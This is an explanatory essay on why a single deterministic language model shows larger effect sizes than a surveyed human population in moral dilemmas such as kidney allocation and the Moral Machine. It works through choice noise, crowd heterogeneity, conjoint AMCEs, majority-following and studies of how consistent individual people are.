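# Why one deterministic agent looks more extreme than the population it imitates

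## One decider, many people, and two kinds of average

A large language model is a program that learns from text to produce more of it. Researchers who study how these models handle value judgements often compare a model's answers with people's answers to the same questions. The human answers usually come from a survey of many people, while the model's answers come from asking one system many times. Researchers summarize both sets as a percentage or an effect size, so the results look like the same kind of number, and the model's number is often larger.

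In an invented example, two patients need the same treatment and only one can have it. Of 100 people, 70 would save the younger patient and 30 the older. A language model asked the same question 100 times saves the younger patient every time. We can measure how much age matters by subtracting the share of choices for the older patient from the share for the younger. This gives 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for the people and 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 for the model. If the share choosing the younger patient is p, the effect is 2p − 1, so an even split gives zero. The human figure is a population effect size, which measures how much a feature changes the share of people choosing an option, averaged over everyone in the survey.

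On this measure, age affects the model's answers two and a half times as much as the people's. But the 0.40 averages one answer from each of a hundred people, while the 1.00 averages a hundred answers from one model. Nobody asked any of the 70 a hundred times, so their individual scores are unknown.

Real studies come close to this. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) took 14 choices between two patients from an earlier study of human participants and put the set to each of several models 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. About 17.3 percent of the human answers differed from the majority choice, compared with between 0.24 percent (Llama-3.3-70B) and 6.19 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the models' answers. Dickerson and colleagues describe this as human variability against AI determinism. That fairly describes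 the two sets of answers, but it is less clear what we can infer from the 17.3 percent about any one participant.

### What a 70/30 split can hide

Suppose 70 of the 100 people always save the younger patient and 30 always save the older. A survey of them splits 70/30. Now suppose nobody has a settled view, and each person picks the younger patient with probability 0.7 on any given day. A survey of these people also returns about 70 votes for the younger patient. People may also both disagree and waver. If 75 of them pick the younger patient nine times in ten, and the other 25 do so one time in ten, the expected count is 67.5 plus 2.5, or 70.

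To tell these populations apart, you would have to survey the same people at least twice. If each new answer is independent of the last, none of the settled people would change their answer in the second survey, but about 42 of the 100 pure waverers would (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), as would about 18 people in the mixed population (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The wavering is choice noise, which is variation in one decider's answers to the same question. Economists call the disagreement between deciders heterogeneity.

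Mixing up the two can lead researchers badly astray, as Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows with data on snacks. Subjects in an earlier experiment chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent, and KitKat over fruit snacks only 61 percent. Read as the record of one wavering person, the last figure looks wrong. Someone who strongly prefers KitKat to M&M's, and mildly prefers M&M's to fruit snacks, ought to pick KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84 percent of the time. One might conclude that KitKat and fruit snacks are peculiarly hard to compare. Yet a crowd in which nobody ever wavers can produce all three figures:

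| Share of the crowd | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat | M&M's | Fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks | KitKat | M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks | M&M's | KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat | Fruit snacks | M&M's |

In this crowd, 58 + 23 + 3 = 84 percent prefer KitKat to M&M's, and the other two figures come from similar sums. Settling the matter would require many repeated choices by each person over every pair, and Si notes that researchers can rarely get such data.

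Most human data probably contain some of each. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) assume that people differ and that every measurement of a preference is noisy. They revisit an old puzzle: the share of people who choose the safer of two gambles tends to exceed the share whose stated valuations favour it. Many researchers took this to mean that people have no stable preferences, but the two shares can differ even when everyone's preferences are stable. In two collections of past experiments, one of 323 and one of 424, 80 to 90 percent of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences when judged by the shares alone. When the team used choices and valuations from the same individuals, and added some assumptions about the shape of the noise, they rejected stability in roughly 80 percent of 84 groupings. The population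 shares alone therefore could not show whether individuals' preferences were stable.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this draw as the ordinary reason ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. If the model has to name a patient immediately, the probabilities of the two answers are roughly the probabilities of the two names. If it writes out some reasoning first, it goes through many draws, and each can change the answer.

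Sampling temperature is a setting that adjusts these probabilities before the software draws a token. At a temperature of 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together, and lower ones favour the most likely tokens. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to choosing the younger patient. Asking it 100 times at temperature 1 produces about 70 answers for the younger patient and an effect of about 0.40, as in the survey. Asking the same model 100 times at temperature 0 produces 100 such answers and an effect of 1.00.

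Determinism here means giving the same answer every time the same question is asked. In theory, setting the temperature to 0 achieves this, but Thinking Machines points out that commercial services still return varying outputs at that setting. A model can also be close to deterministic at temperature 1 if it puts 0.99 of the probability on one answer. This happened in the kidney experiments, where Dickerson and colleagues left every model at a temperature of 1 and still got very little variation. With some recent models, the experimenter can't control the temperature. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, the temperature a user sets has no effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

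### Agreeing with the majority and matching the split

In the example, the model's usual answer is the younger patient, which is also the most common answer among the 100 people. This is modal alignment, which means that a model's usual answer matches a population's most common answer.

The model does worse on distributional alignment, which is agreement between the spread of a model's answers and the spread of a population's answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, measure it with the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human share and the model's share for each possible answer. In the example, it is half of (0.30 + 0.30), or 0.30, on a scale where 0 means identical spreads and 1 means no overlap. Here, 0.30 is the share of people who gave an answer that the model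 never gives.

A model can score a low distance without sharing people's preferences. A model that tossed a fair coin between the patients would score half of (0.20 + 0.20), or 0.20, which is lower than the score of the model that always sides with the majority, although a coin has no preference about age. Always siding with the majority gives a lower distance than the coin only when the majority exceeds 75 percent. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) found a similar effect when it compared survey answers from 66 countries and regions with the percentages that one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, wrote out when asked for a distribution of opinion. Mongolia was the second closest to the model because Mongolian opinion on those questions was spread almost evenly over the options. The paper also distinguishes the distribution that a model can write down from the one that its own answers follow. A model could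 write that 70 percent of people would save the younger patient and still choose the younger patient every time.

The distance also depends heavily on how divided the people are. A model that always gives the majority's answer is 5 points away from a population that splits 95/5, 30 points from one that splits 70/30, and 50 points from one that splits evenly. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in situational judgement tests, which are short scenarios with a choice of actions. Where people were most divided, many models were close to the maximum possible gap of 50 points, and for most models the gap fell sharply as human agreement grew.

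Whether a model should match the split is a separate question. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model distributionally pluralistic if it gives each response with the same probability as a given reference population. It adds that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

### Conjoint experiments and the Moral Machine

Real patients differ in more than age, as do the people in most studies that compare models with humans. To separate the effects of these features, researchers use conjoint experiments, in which each respondent chooses between profiles whose features vary at random. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) reports one such experiment, in which 311 Americans each saw six pairs of imaginary presidential candidates with eight attributes, including income, religion, age and military service.

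The quantity that Hainmueller and colleagues proposed for such data is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE: the change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its features changes, averaged over the other features and over respondents. For income it works like this. Take a rich candidate with some particular set of other traits, facing some particular opponent, and find the probability that people choose that candidate. Make the candidate poor, leave everything else alone, and find the probability again. Subtract. Then do the same for every other combination of traits and opponents, and take the weighted average of the differences. In symbols,

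AMCE = E[ Yᵢ(rich, rest) − Yᵢ(poor, rest) ],

where Yᵢ is 1 if respondent i chooses the candidate and 0 otherwise, and "rest" stands for all the other traits on both sides. The average E runs over the respondents as well as over the traits, so a voter drawn to wealth and a voter put off by it cancel out.

Much of the work on models and moral choice takes its figures for human choices from one very large conjoint experiment, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to its website decided whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. People from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million such decisions. The scenarios covered nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or less fit, higher or lower social status, passengers or pedestrians, lawful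 or unlawful crossing, and staying or swerving.

A full session had 13 scenarios, two for each of six kinds of contrast between characters and one random. The scenarios about age paired a child with an adult, an adult with an elderly person, or a child with an elderly person, always of the same gender, and put between one and five characters on each side. To compute the effects, Awad and colleagues turned every scenario into two rows of data, one per group, and marked each row 1 if the respondent spared that group and 0 if not. They then fitted a linear regression of this mark on the feature, using weights to correct for some road situations coming up more often than others. For a feature with two values, this regression gives the difference between two averages. For age, that is the share of younger groups that respondents spared minus the share of older groups they spared.

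The result for age was 0.49. Younger characters always faced older ones, so the two shares add up to one, and a difference of 0.49 between them means that roughly 74 or 75 choices in every 100 favored the younger side, close to the invented 70/30 split. The standard error was only 0.0008 because there were so many choices, and it does not measure how far respondents agreed. A session with two or three age scenarios, each with different characters, also gives little idea of how consistent any one visitor was.

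The AMCE also depends on which characters are paired. Late in the project, Awad and colleagues added some scenarios with similar characters on both sides, but left them out of the main results. They expected that giving these pairs equal weight would halve the effect for age, to about 0.25. It would also halve the score of an agent that always spares the young, from 1.00 to 0.50, with no change in its behaviour. Because the highest possible AMCE depends on the mix of pairs, a model's score is comparable with a population's only if both faced the same mix.

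The human data are also open to doubt. The visitors selected themselves, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, used studies with a revised design to argue that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the trolley-type dilemma. Their objection affects whether 0.49 is a good guide to what people want from cars. It matters less when a model faces the same dilemmas and we are asking only which of the two numbers is larger, and why.

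Takemoto (2023) made that comparison in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*. Takemoto presented the dilemmas as text to four models, 10,000 to GPT-4 and 50,000 each to GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and computed their AMCEs with the original study's code. Several effects were larger than the human ones. Takemoto suggested that models might lean toward "more uncompromising decisions" than people, perhaps because training often rewards confident predictions. But an AMCE averages over both features and respondents, and the human data had millions of respondents while each model's data had one.

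Some later researchers have avoided comparing the sizes directly. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) use Moral Machine scores that run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. Japan scores 0.00 on saving the many over the few, although Japanese respondents on balance favoured the many. These scores and a model's choice frequencies are in different units, so Ng and Kasneci test whether the model's choices put the countries in the right order.

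Many other studies do compare the sizes, and report that the model is more extreme than humans. The model itself may differ from people, either by favouring the younger patient in cases where most people would not, or by holding to its choice where a single person would waver. But the result may also come only from comparing one decider's answers with the average of a divided crowd. When does each explanation apply?

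## Why averaging over people shrinks an effect and following the majority enlarges it

A population effect size is the average of the effects on individual people. In the crowd where 70 people always save the younger patient and 30 always save the older, age has an effect of +1 on each of the 70 and −1 on each of the 30, so the average is (70 − 30)/100 = 0.40. Age fully determines each person's choice, and the average is below 1 only because the effects on the 30 cancel out the effects on 30 of the 70.

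Real people also waver. Response stability is the share of repeated askings in which one person gives their own most frequent answer. Suppose it is 86 percent for everyone, and the same 70 people lean towards the younger patient. Each of them now saves the younger patient 86 times in 100 and the older 14 times, which is an individual effect of 0.72. For the other 30 the effect is −0.72. The crowd's effect falls to 0.7 × 0.72 − 0.3 × 0.72 = 0.288, or about 0.29. In general,

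population effect = (2r − 1) × (2m − 1),

where r is response stability and m is the share of people who lean towards the younger patient.

A stability of 86 percent is realistic. Two answers from one person match when both follow the person's lean or both go against it. At 86 percent stability, this happens 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) gave people the same conjoint task twice, moments apart, and the two answers matched about 75 percent of the time.

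A model that saves the younger patient every time has an effect of 1.00, which is about 3.5 times the crowd's 0.29 but only 1.4 times the effect for a single person. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from averaging over people, whose opposing preferences partly cancel out.

The formula also works backwards. If a survey finds an effect of 0.40 and stability is 86 percent, then 2m − 1 is 0.40/0.72, or 0.56, and about 78 percent of people lean towards the younger patient. Clayton and colleagues correct conjoint results on a similar principle, assuming that each respondent has a preference but reports the opposite with some probability below one half. The correction often makes an effect larger, but they warn that it can also weaken an effect or reverse its sign. A reversal is possible when one side wavers more than the other. If 55 of 100 people lean towards the younger patient but follow that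 lean only 60 percent of the time, while the other 45 follow theirs 90 percent of the time, a survey finds only 33 + 4.5 = 37.5 votes for the younger patient, even though most people lean that way.

### Two features at once

Now let the patients differ in two ways. One is younger, and one has dependants. Call one of them the left patient, and code age as +1 if the left patient is the younger and −1 if the older. Code dependants as +1 if the left patient has them and −1 if the right patient does. Suppose the share of people who choose the left patient is

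p = 1 / (1 + e^−(1.0 × age + 0.5 × dependants)).

This is the logistic function, which turns any total into a share between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives an even split. The weights of 1.0 and 0.5 mean that age counts twice as much as dependants.

Beside these people, put an agent that practises majority-following, which means always choosing the option that more than half of a population would choose.

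| Left patient | Total | People choosing left | Majority-follower choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, with dependants | 1.5 | 82% | 100% |
| Younger, without dependants | 0.5 | 62% | 100% |
| Older, with dependants | −0.5 | 38% | 0% |
| Older, without dependants | −1.5 | 18% | 0% |

On average, people choose the left patient 72 percent of the time when that patient is younger and 28 percent when older, so age has an effect of 0.44. They choose the left patient 60 percent of the time when that patient has dependants and 40 percent otherwise, so dependants have an effect of 0.20. For the majority-follower, the effect of age is 1 and the effect of dependants is 0.

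The majority-follower copies the majority choices of people who care about dependants, but not enough to change which patient most of them choose. Its figures therefore show no effect of dependants, and someone who saw only those figures might think it had a rigid rule that age comes first and dependants never matter. If both patients were the same age, 62 percent of people would choose the one with dependants, and the majority-follower would choose that patient every time.

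However, a weaker feature does not always vanish. If we add a third feature, time on the waiting list, and set the weights to 1.0 for age and 0.6 each for dependants and waiting time, the two weaker features together can outweigh age. When the younger patient has no dependants and has waited less, the total is 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, and only 45 percent of people choose the younger patient. The effects over all eight combinations are as follows.

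| | Age | Dependants | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Majority-follower | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agent that always saves the younger | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Here, following the majority hardly changes the effect of age but more than doubles the other two effects, so the agent appears to give all three features equal weight. The table also distinguishes the majority-follower from an agent that actually has a rigid rule about age, which the two-feature experiment could not do. To test for a rigid rule, a researcher therefore needs scenarios in which the weaker features together oppose the strongest one.

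These distortions can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, reran six published conjoint studies with language models in place of the respondents, giving each simulated respondent the background of one real respondent. The models sometimes recovered the direction of an effect but estimated its size poorly. Following the majority would produce such errors, but so would many other faults.

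### Small nudges and large jumps

Suppose 48 percent of people accept a proposal, and a change of wording raises this to 54 percent, an effect of 6 percentage points. An agent that follows the majority goes from never accepting to always accepting, an effect of 100 points. If the wording had instead raised acceptance from 54 to 90 percent, the agent would not have changed its answer.

Over many questions, these jumps and non-jumps can balance out. If starting support for a large set of proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a nudge that adds 6 points to each carries about 6 percent of them past 50 percent. The majority-follower switches its answer only on those proposals, so its average effect is about 6 points, the same as people's.

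The majority-follower is more sensitive than people on average when many proposals start close to an even split. If starting support is spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent, the nudge gives a majority to every proposal that starts between 44 and 50 percent, which is 30 percent of them. The average effect on the majority-follower is therefore 30 points, five times the 6-point effect on people. Researchers often want dilemmas on which people disagree, and choosing them makes this enlargement more likely.

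### Strong preferences or little noise

Many models fall between a divided crowd and a perfectly deterministic agent. Economists describe these cases with random utility models, in which a decider assigns each option a value, adds random error to each value, and picks the option with the higher total. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) studies a standard version, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. The probability of choosing one option over another is the logistic function of d/σ, where d is the difference in their values and σ (sigma) sets the amount of noise.

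For our two patients, we divide the total, 1.0 × age + 0.5 × dependants, by σ. If we double both weights and also double σ, every choice probability stays the same, so we can learn only the ratio of taste to noise from choices. Li and Xu therefore fix σ in advance and estimate only the weights. As σ approaches zero, the decider always takes the option with the higher value, and as σ grows, the choices approach a coin toss.

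The next table keeps the weights at 1.0 and 0.5 and changes only the noise.

| Noise (σ) | Effect of age | Effect of dependants |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 (the people above) | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 1/3 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 1/10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | 1.00 | 0 |

As noise falls, the effect of age always grows, while the effect of dependants rises slightly and then disappears. A model with a third of the noise would show an effect of age almost twice as large as people do and a slightly smaller effect of dependants, even though the ratio of its two weights is the same as theirs.

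One remedy is to fit a logistic regression to each set of answers and compare the ratios of the weights. The ratio of the age weight to the dependants weight is 2 to 1 in every row of the table that has some noise. The method fails for a fully deterministic model, because the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so no finite weights fit best. In the two-feature experiment, we could learn only that the model gives age more weight than dependants, not whether it gives twice or a hundred times as much.

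People also differ in how noisy their choices are. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a work on consumer choice, discusses the argument that much of the variation between consumers is variation in noise, with choice behaviour "simply more random for some consumers than others". A noisier person's weights all look smaller than a less noisy person's, even if the two rank the features in the same way.

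### Why a crowd's weights are smaller than its members'

The logistic weights of 1.0 and 0.5 describe a crowd as a whole, and each member can have larger weights even if all members agree on the direction of an effect.

Suppose people are asked whether a hospital should offer one patient an expensive treatment, and some approve almost every patient while others approve almost none. Suppose also that making the patient young instead of old raises everyone's log-odds of approval by 2. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, the scale on which logistic weights add up.) A person in the middle goes from approving 27 percent of the time to 73 percent. Someone much more generous, whose log-odds are 4 higher, goes from 95 to 99 percent. The same shift in log-odds raises the generous person's approval rate less because it was already near 100 percent.

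The crowd's shares average over all of these people. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, give an approximation, due to Zeger, Liang and Albert, for what happens to the weight:

crowd's weight ≈ individual weight / √(1 + 0.346 s²),

where s is the standard deviation of people's general leanings, measured in log-odds. If s is 2, the square root is about 1.54, and the shift of 2 shrinks to about 1.30. Approval in the crowd rises from about 34 to 66 percent, a difference of 0.31, compared with 0.46 for the person in the middle. The 0.31 is still the average of the individual differences in percentage terms. On the log-odds scale, however, the crowd's shift of 1.30 is smaller than that of every person in it.

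Pavlou and colleagues simulated the same effect in medicine, with patients grouped in 100 centres that had different underlying risks. When they predicted risk as if every patient attended an average centre, the predictions were too extreme for patients from new centres. They measured this with a calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions have the right spread and less than 1 when they are spread too widely. With the largest differences between centres, the slope was 0.79. Averaging the predictions over the range of possible centres made them less extreme and raised the slope to 0.98.

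The formula assumes that people's leanings follow a normal distribution. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024), by contrast, reviews the bridge distribution, under which the crowd's weights exactly equal the individual weights times a constant. *Deviations from the population-averaged versus cluster-specific relationship for clustered binary data* presents datasets in which the shrinkage need not occur, including some where answers from the same group are negatively correlated. A survey respondent trying to be even-handed might produce such a correlation by approving one patient because they had refused the last.

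A larger logistic weight in a model than in human data is weak evidence that the model has a stronger preference. The human weight may be smaller because individuals choose inconsistently, have different baseline preferences, or disagree about the feature.

### The same half point on a rating scale

The comparison can also go wrong in studies that ask for ratings instead of choices, even without a majority to follow. Researchers often report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers.

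Suppose a change of wording raises the average rating by half a point on a seven-point scale, both in a survey of people and in repeated answers from a model. If the people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. If the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standardised effect is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. The model's effect is five times as large only because its answers are less spread out.

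A fairer divisor would be the spread of one person's repeated ratings. If that were 0.6, the standardised effect for a single person would be 0.83, and the model's would be twice as large instead of five times as large. Few surveys collect enough repeated ratings from the same person to estimate this spread. Reporting the difference in scale points avoids the problem, and so does dividing both differences by the human standard deviation.

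### What an AMCE says about a majority

In the examples so far, the majority-follower's effects have either had the same sign as people's or been zero. With an AMCE, which averages over other features as well as over people, they can also have the opposite sign. The explanation comes from a dispute among political scientists over what an AMCE means.

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that an AMCE can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, which has five voters and four candidates.

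| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

Three of the five voters prefer the man whenever both candidates belong to the same party. If every candidate faces each of the other three in a two-way vote, the male Republican collects 9 votes in total, the female Republican 10, the male Democrat 5 and the female Democrat 6. The men receive 14 of a possible 30 votes and the women 16 of 30, so the AMCE for being male is −2/30, or about −0.07.

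The majority prefers men, but the effect is negative because the voters differ in how much gender matters to them. Voters 4 and 5 rank both women above both men. Voters 1, 2 and 3 put party first and use gender only to choose within a party. Gender therefore decides more contests for the two voters who prefer women.

Abramson and colleagues object that political scientists often read AMCEs as majority preferences. Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, three of whom had proposed the AMCE, replied that it measures how much a feature changes a candidate's average share of the vote, which students of elections also want to know. For that purpose, a voter who cares a lot about gender should count for more than one who barely notices it. Imai says the two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the AMCE is useful for studying elections. The disagreement disappears if the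 effect of each feature doesn't depend on the other features or on who is answering.

Both sides also recognise that the AMCE is related to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower. The totals of 9, 10, 5 and 6 above are Borda scores. People have long disagreed about whether a society should count votes this way. Maskin (2022) defends the Borda count partly because it responds to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan compare how far majority rule and the Borda count depart from the principle each violates, and find majority rule superior.

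However that argument is settled, the AMCE can mislead a researcher who compares a model with voters. In the same six contests, a majority-follower picks the male Republican three times, the female Republican twice, the male Democrat once and the female Democrat never. Men win four of their six appearances and women two of six, so the majority-follower's AMCE for being male is +0.33, compared with −0.07 for the voters. A researcher might report that the agent had reversed the human preference about gender, although it agreed with the human majority in every contest.

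An AMCE also gives only a loose idea of how many people prefer a feature. Abramson and colleagues provide a method for bounding that number, but when age is the only difference between two patients, we can find rough bounds by hand. Among 100 people, an effect of 0.40 could arise if everyone chose the younger patient 70 percent of the time, or if 40 people always chose the younger patient and the other 60 tossed a coin. The share of people who lean towards the younger patient could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent.

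Following the majority on every pair can produce a pattern of choices that no single person would make. Si gives the classic case of three equal groups that rank three options as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so an agent that follows the majority has no consistent ranking, even though every person does.

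### The majority benchmark

To find out whether majority-following could explain a model's larger effect, we can imagine an agent that picks the human majority's choice in every scenario of the same experiment. We compute this agent's effect size from the human data and call it the majority benchmark.

The calculation starts with the share of people who chose each option in each scenario. The larger share becomes 1 and the smaller becomes 0, or both become one half if there is a tie. The effect sizes are then computed from these new numbers, with the same formula and mix of scenarios as for the model.

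Its main ingredient comes from the AMCE dispute. Imai lists an alternative quantity from Bansak and colleagues, the probability that a candidate with a given feature wins a majority. The majority benchmark is the difference between two such probabilities. For age, it is

B = E[ 1{p(younger, rest) > ½} ] − E[ 1{p(older, rest) > ½} ],

where p is the share of people who choose the patient, "rest" stands for all the other features on both sides, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. The AMCE averages the shares themselves, while the benchmark first turns each share into a win or a loss.

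In the two-feature example, the benchmark is 1 for age and 0 for dependants. If a model scored 0.97 and 0.02, it would look extreme next to people's 0.44 and 0.20, but majority-following would account for nearly all of the difference. In the five-voter example, the benchmark is +0.33, so majority-following also explains a change of sign. The same method works for a nudge if we compute the benchmark with and without the new wording and count how many scenarios change sides.

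An AMCE alone does not determine the benchmark. The Moral Machine's effect for age is 0.49. If most people spared the young in every scenario, the benchmark would be 1.00. If instead everyone spared the young in 49 percent of scenarios and a tiny majority spared the old in the rest, the AMCE would still be 0.49, but the benchmark would be 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02. The second case is far-fetched, but only the shares for individual scenarios can rule it out.

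Those shares are often hard to get. Suppose the patients differ in eight features, each with two possible values. That makes 256 different patients and 32,640 possible pairs. If 300 people judged six pairs each, they would cover at most 1,800 pairs, so most pairs would have no human answers. A researcher would have to estimate the missing majorities with a statistical model, such as the logistic one above, and the benchmark would depend on how well that model fits.

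When a population is almost evenly split, a small sample can show the wrong majority or none at all. If 55 percent of a population favours one option, a sample of 20 people will show a majority for the other option about 25 percent of the time, and a tie about 16 percent of the time. Experiments with a few scenarios and many respondents for each suit this test much better.

Most models also have some noise left, so their effects may fall between the human effect and the benchmark, or outside that range. In the table that varied the noise, halving it raised the effect of dependants from 0.20 to 0.22, although the benchmark was 0, so it helps to check each scenario as well as the averages. With the noise halved, the decider chose the majority's option 95 percent of the time where people chose it 82 percent, and 73 percent where people chose it 62 percent. If a model agrees with the majority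 at least as often as people do in every scenario, it has exaggerated the human pattern without departing from it.

Majority-following cannot explain a model that regularly picks the option most people reject. In the experiment with three features, the agent that always saved the younger patient gave age more weight than people did. Its effect for age was 1.00, against a benchmark of 0.50. To reach 1.00, it had to side with the 45 percent who chose the younger patient when dependants and waiting time both favoured the older one.

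Following the majority also can't create an effect where the human majorities show none. If swapping the order in which the two patients appear never changes which patient most people choose, the benchmark for order is zero. In that case, a model that picks the first patient 65 percent of the time and the second 35 percent, with everything else balanced, has an order effect of 0.30 that can't come from following the majority.

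## How consistent one person is when asked again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how consistently people answer the same moral question. They showed online participants pairs of fictional kidney patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. They ran two studies, each with up to ten sessions over two weeks and 60 pairs per session. Six pairs, three meant to be easy and three meant to be hard, appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

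Thirty people signed up for Study One and 82 for Study Two, but the results cover only those who answered at least 300 questions, 19 in Study One and 52 in Study Two. People who keep returning for two weeks may be more careful than those who drop out, so the figures may overstate how consistent the average person is.

| Pair | Answers favouring the more popular patient | Average stability of one person | Estimated share of people leaning that way |
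|---|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 98.9–99.5% | about 100% |
| Study One, hard pair 1 | 92.0% | 95.3% | 96% |
| Study One, hard pair 2 | 92.1% | 93.9% | 98% |
| Study One, hard pair 3 | 59.0% | 89.7% | 61% |
| Study Two, three easy pairs | 99.2–99.7% | 99.0–99.6% | about 100% |
| Study Two, hard pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 68% |
| Study Two, hard pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 54% |
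| Study Two, hard pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 79% |

The last column corrects the observed split for choice noise, assuming that everyone is equally stable. On the easy pairs, the rare dissenting answers could all be noise. If everybody leaned the same way and answered that way 99 percent of the time, the answers would split 99 to 1.

In hard pair 2 of Study Two, the answers split 52.9 to 47.1 between two patients, yet participants gave their own usual answer 86.4 percent of the time. Patient A stood to gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and was underweight. Patient B stood to gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and was obese.

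The difference between the two patients' shares of the answers is 0.06 for the whole group and 0.73 for a person of average stability. For a model that always chose the same patient, the difference would be 1.00, about 17 times the group's but only 1.4 times the individual's.

Consistency varied a good deal between participants. On this pair, 15 participants chose the same patient every time, while eight chose their usual patient less than 70 percent of the time. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested on similar dilemmas were more consistent than the average participant on hard pairs, but not more than the most consistent participants.

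Stability can't fall below 50 percent, because a person's more frequent answer always makes up at least half of their answers. The measure also tends to be too high when there are few repeats. A person who tossed a coin each time would average 75 percent over two askings, 62 percent over ten and 59 percent over twenty. Participants in Study Two saw each repeated pair up to 20 times, so coin-tossing can't account for their average of 86 percent. The bias is also small for people who rarely change their answers.

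### Why people waver on hard pairs

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the inconsistency. On the pair that split people almost evenly, participants took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds on average) than when they gave it (9.1 seconds). Slips of the finger are also unlikely, because participants in Study Two were asked to confirm each choice, and they changed their answer at that point on fewer than 2 percent of the repeated trials.

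Participants wavered more when they saw the two patients as close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's answers and used its weights to give every patient a total score. On the hard pairs in Study Two, people were less stable when the two totals were close (the correlation between stability and the gap was 0.43). A random utility model predicts this, since an error of a given size is more likely to reverse a close decision. Some of these people may also have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick a different one each day without any change in their values.

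Besides looking at the six repeated pairs, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session of each participant and checked how often the models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs. In Study Two, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 percent. This difference is smaller than one would expect if people agreed with themselves much more than with others.

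However, the method probably understates the difference. Each session model learned from about 60 answers, and even when those answers came from a perfectly consistent rule, the session models agreed only 88.6 percent of the time. The models of different people had less of this error because each learned from all of one person's sessions. Random pairs probably also include many on which almost everyone agrees. The repeated pairs are therefore better evidence of how people answer questions that divide them.

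### A change of mind or noise

Some people may have changed their answers because they changed their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with a larger group and eight patient features. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, which were about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly divided.

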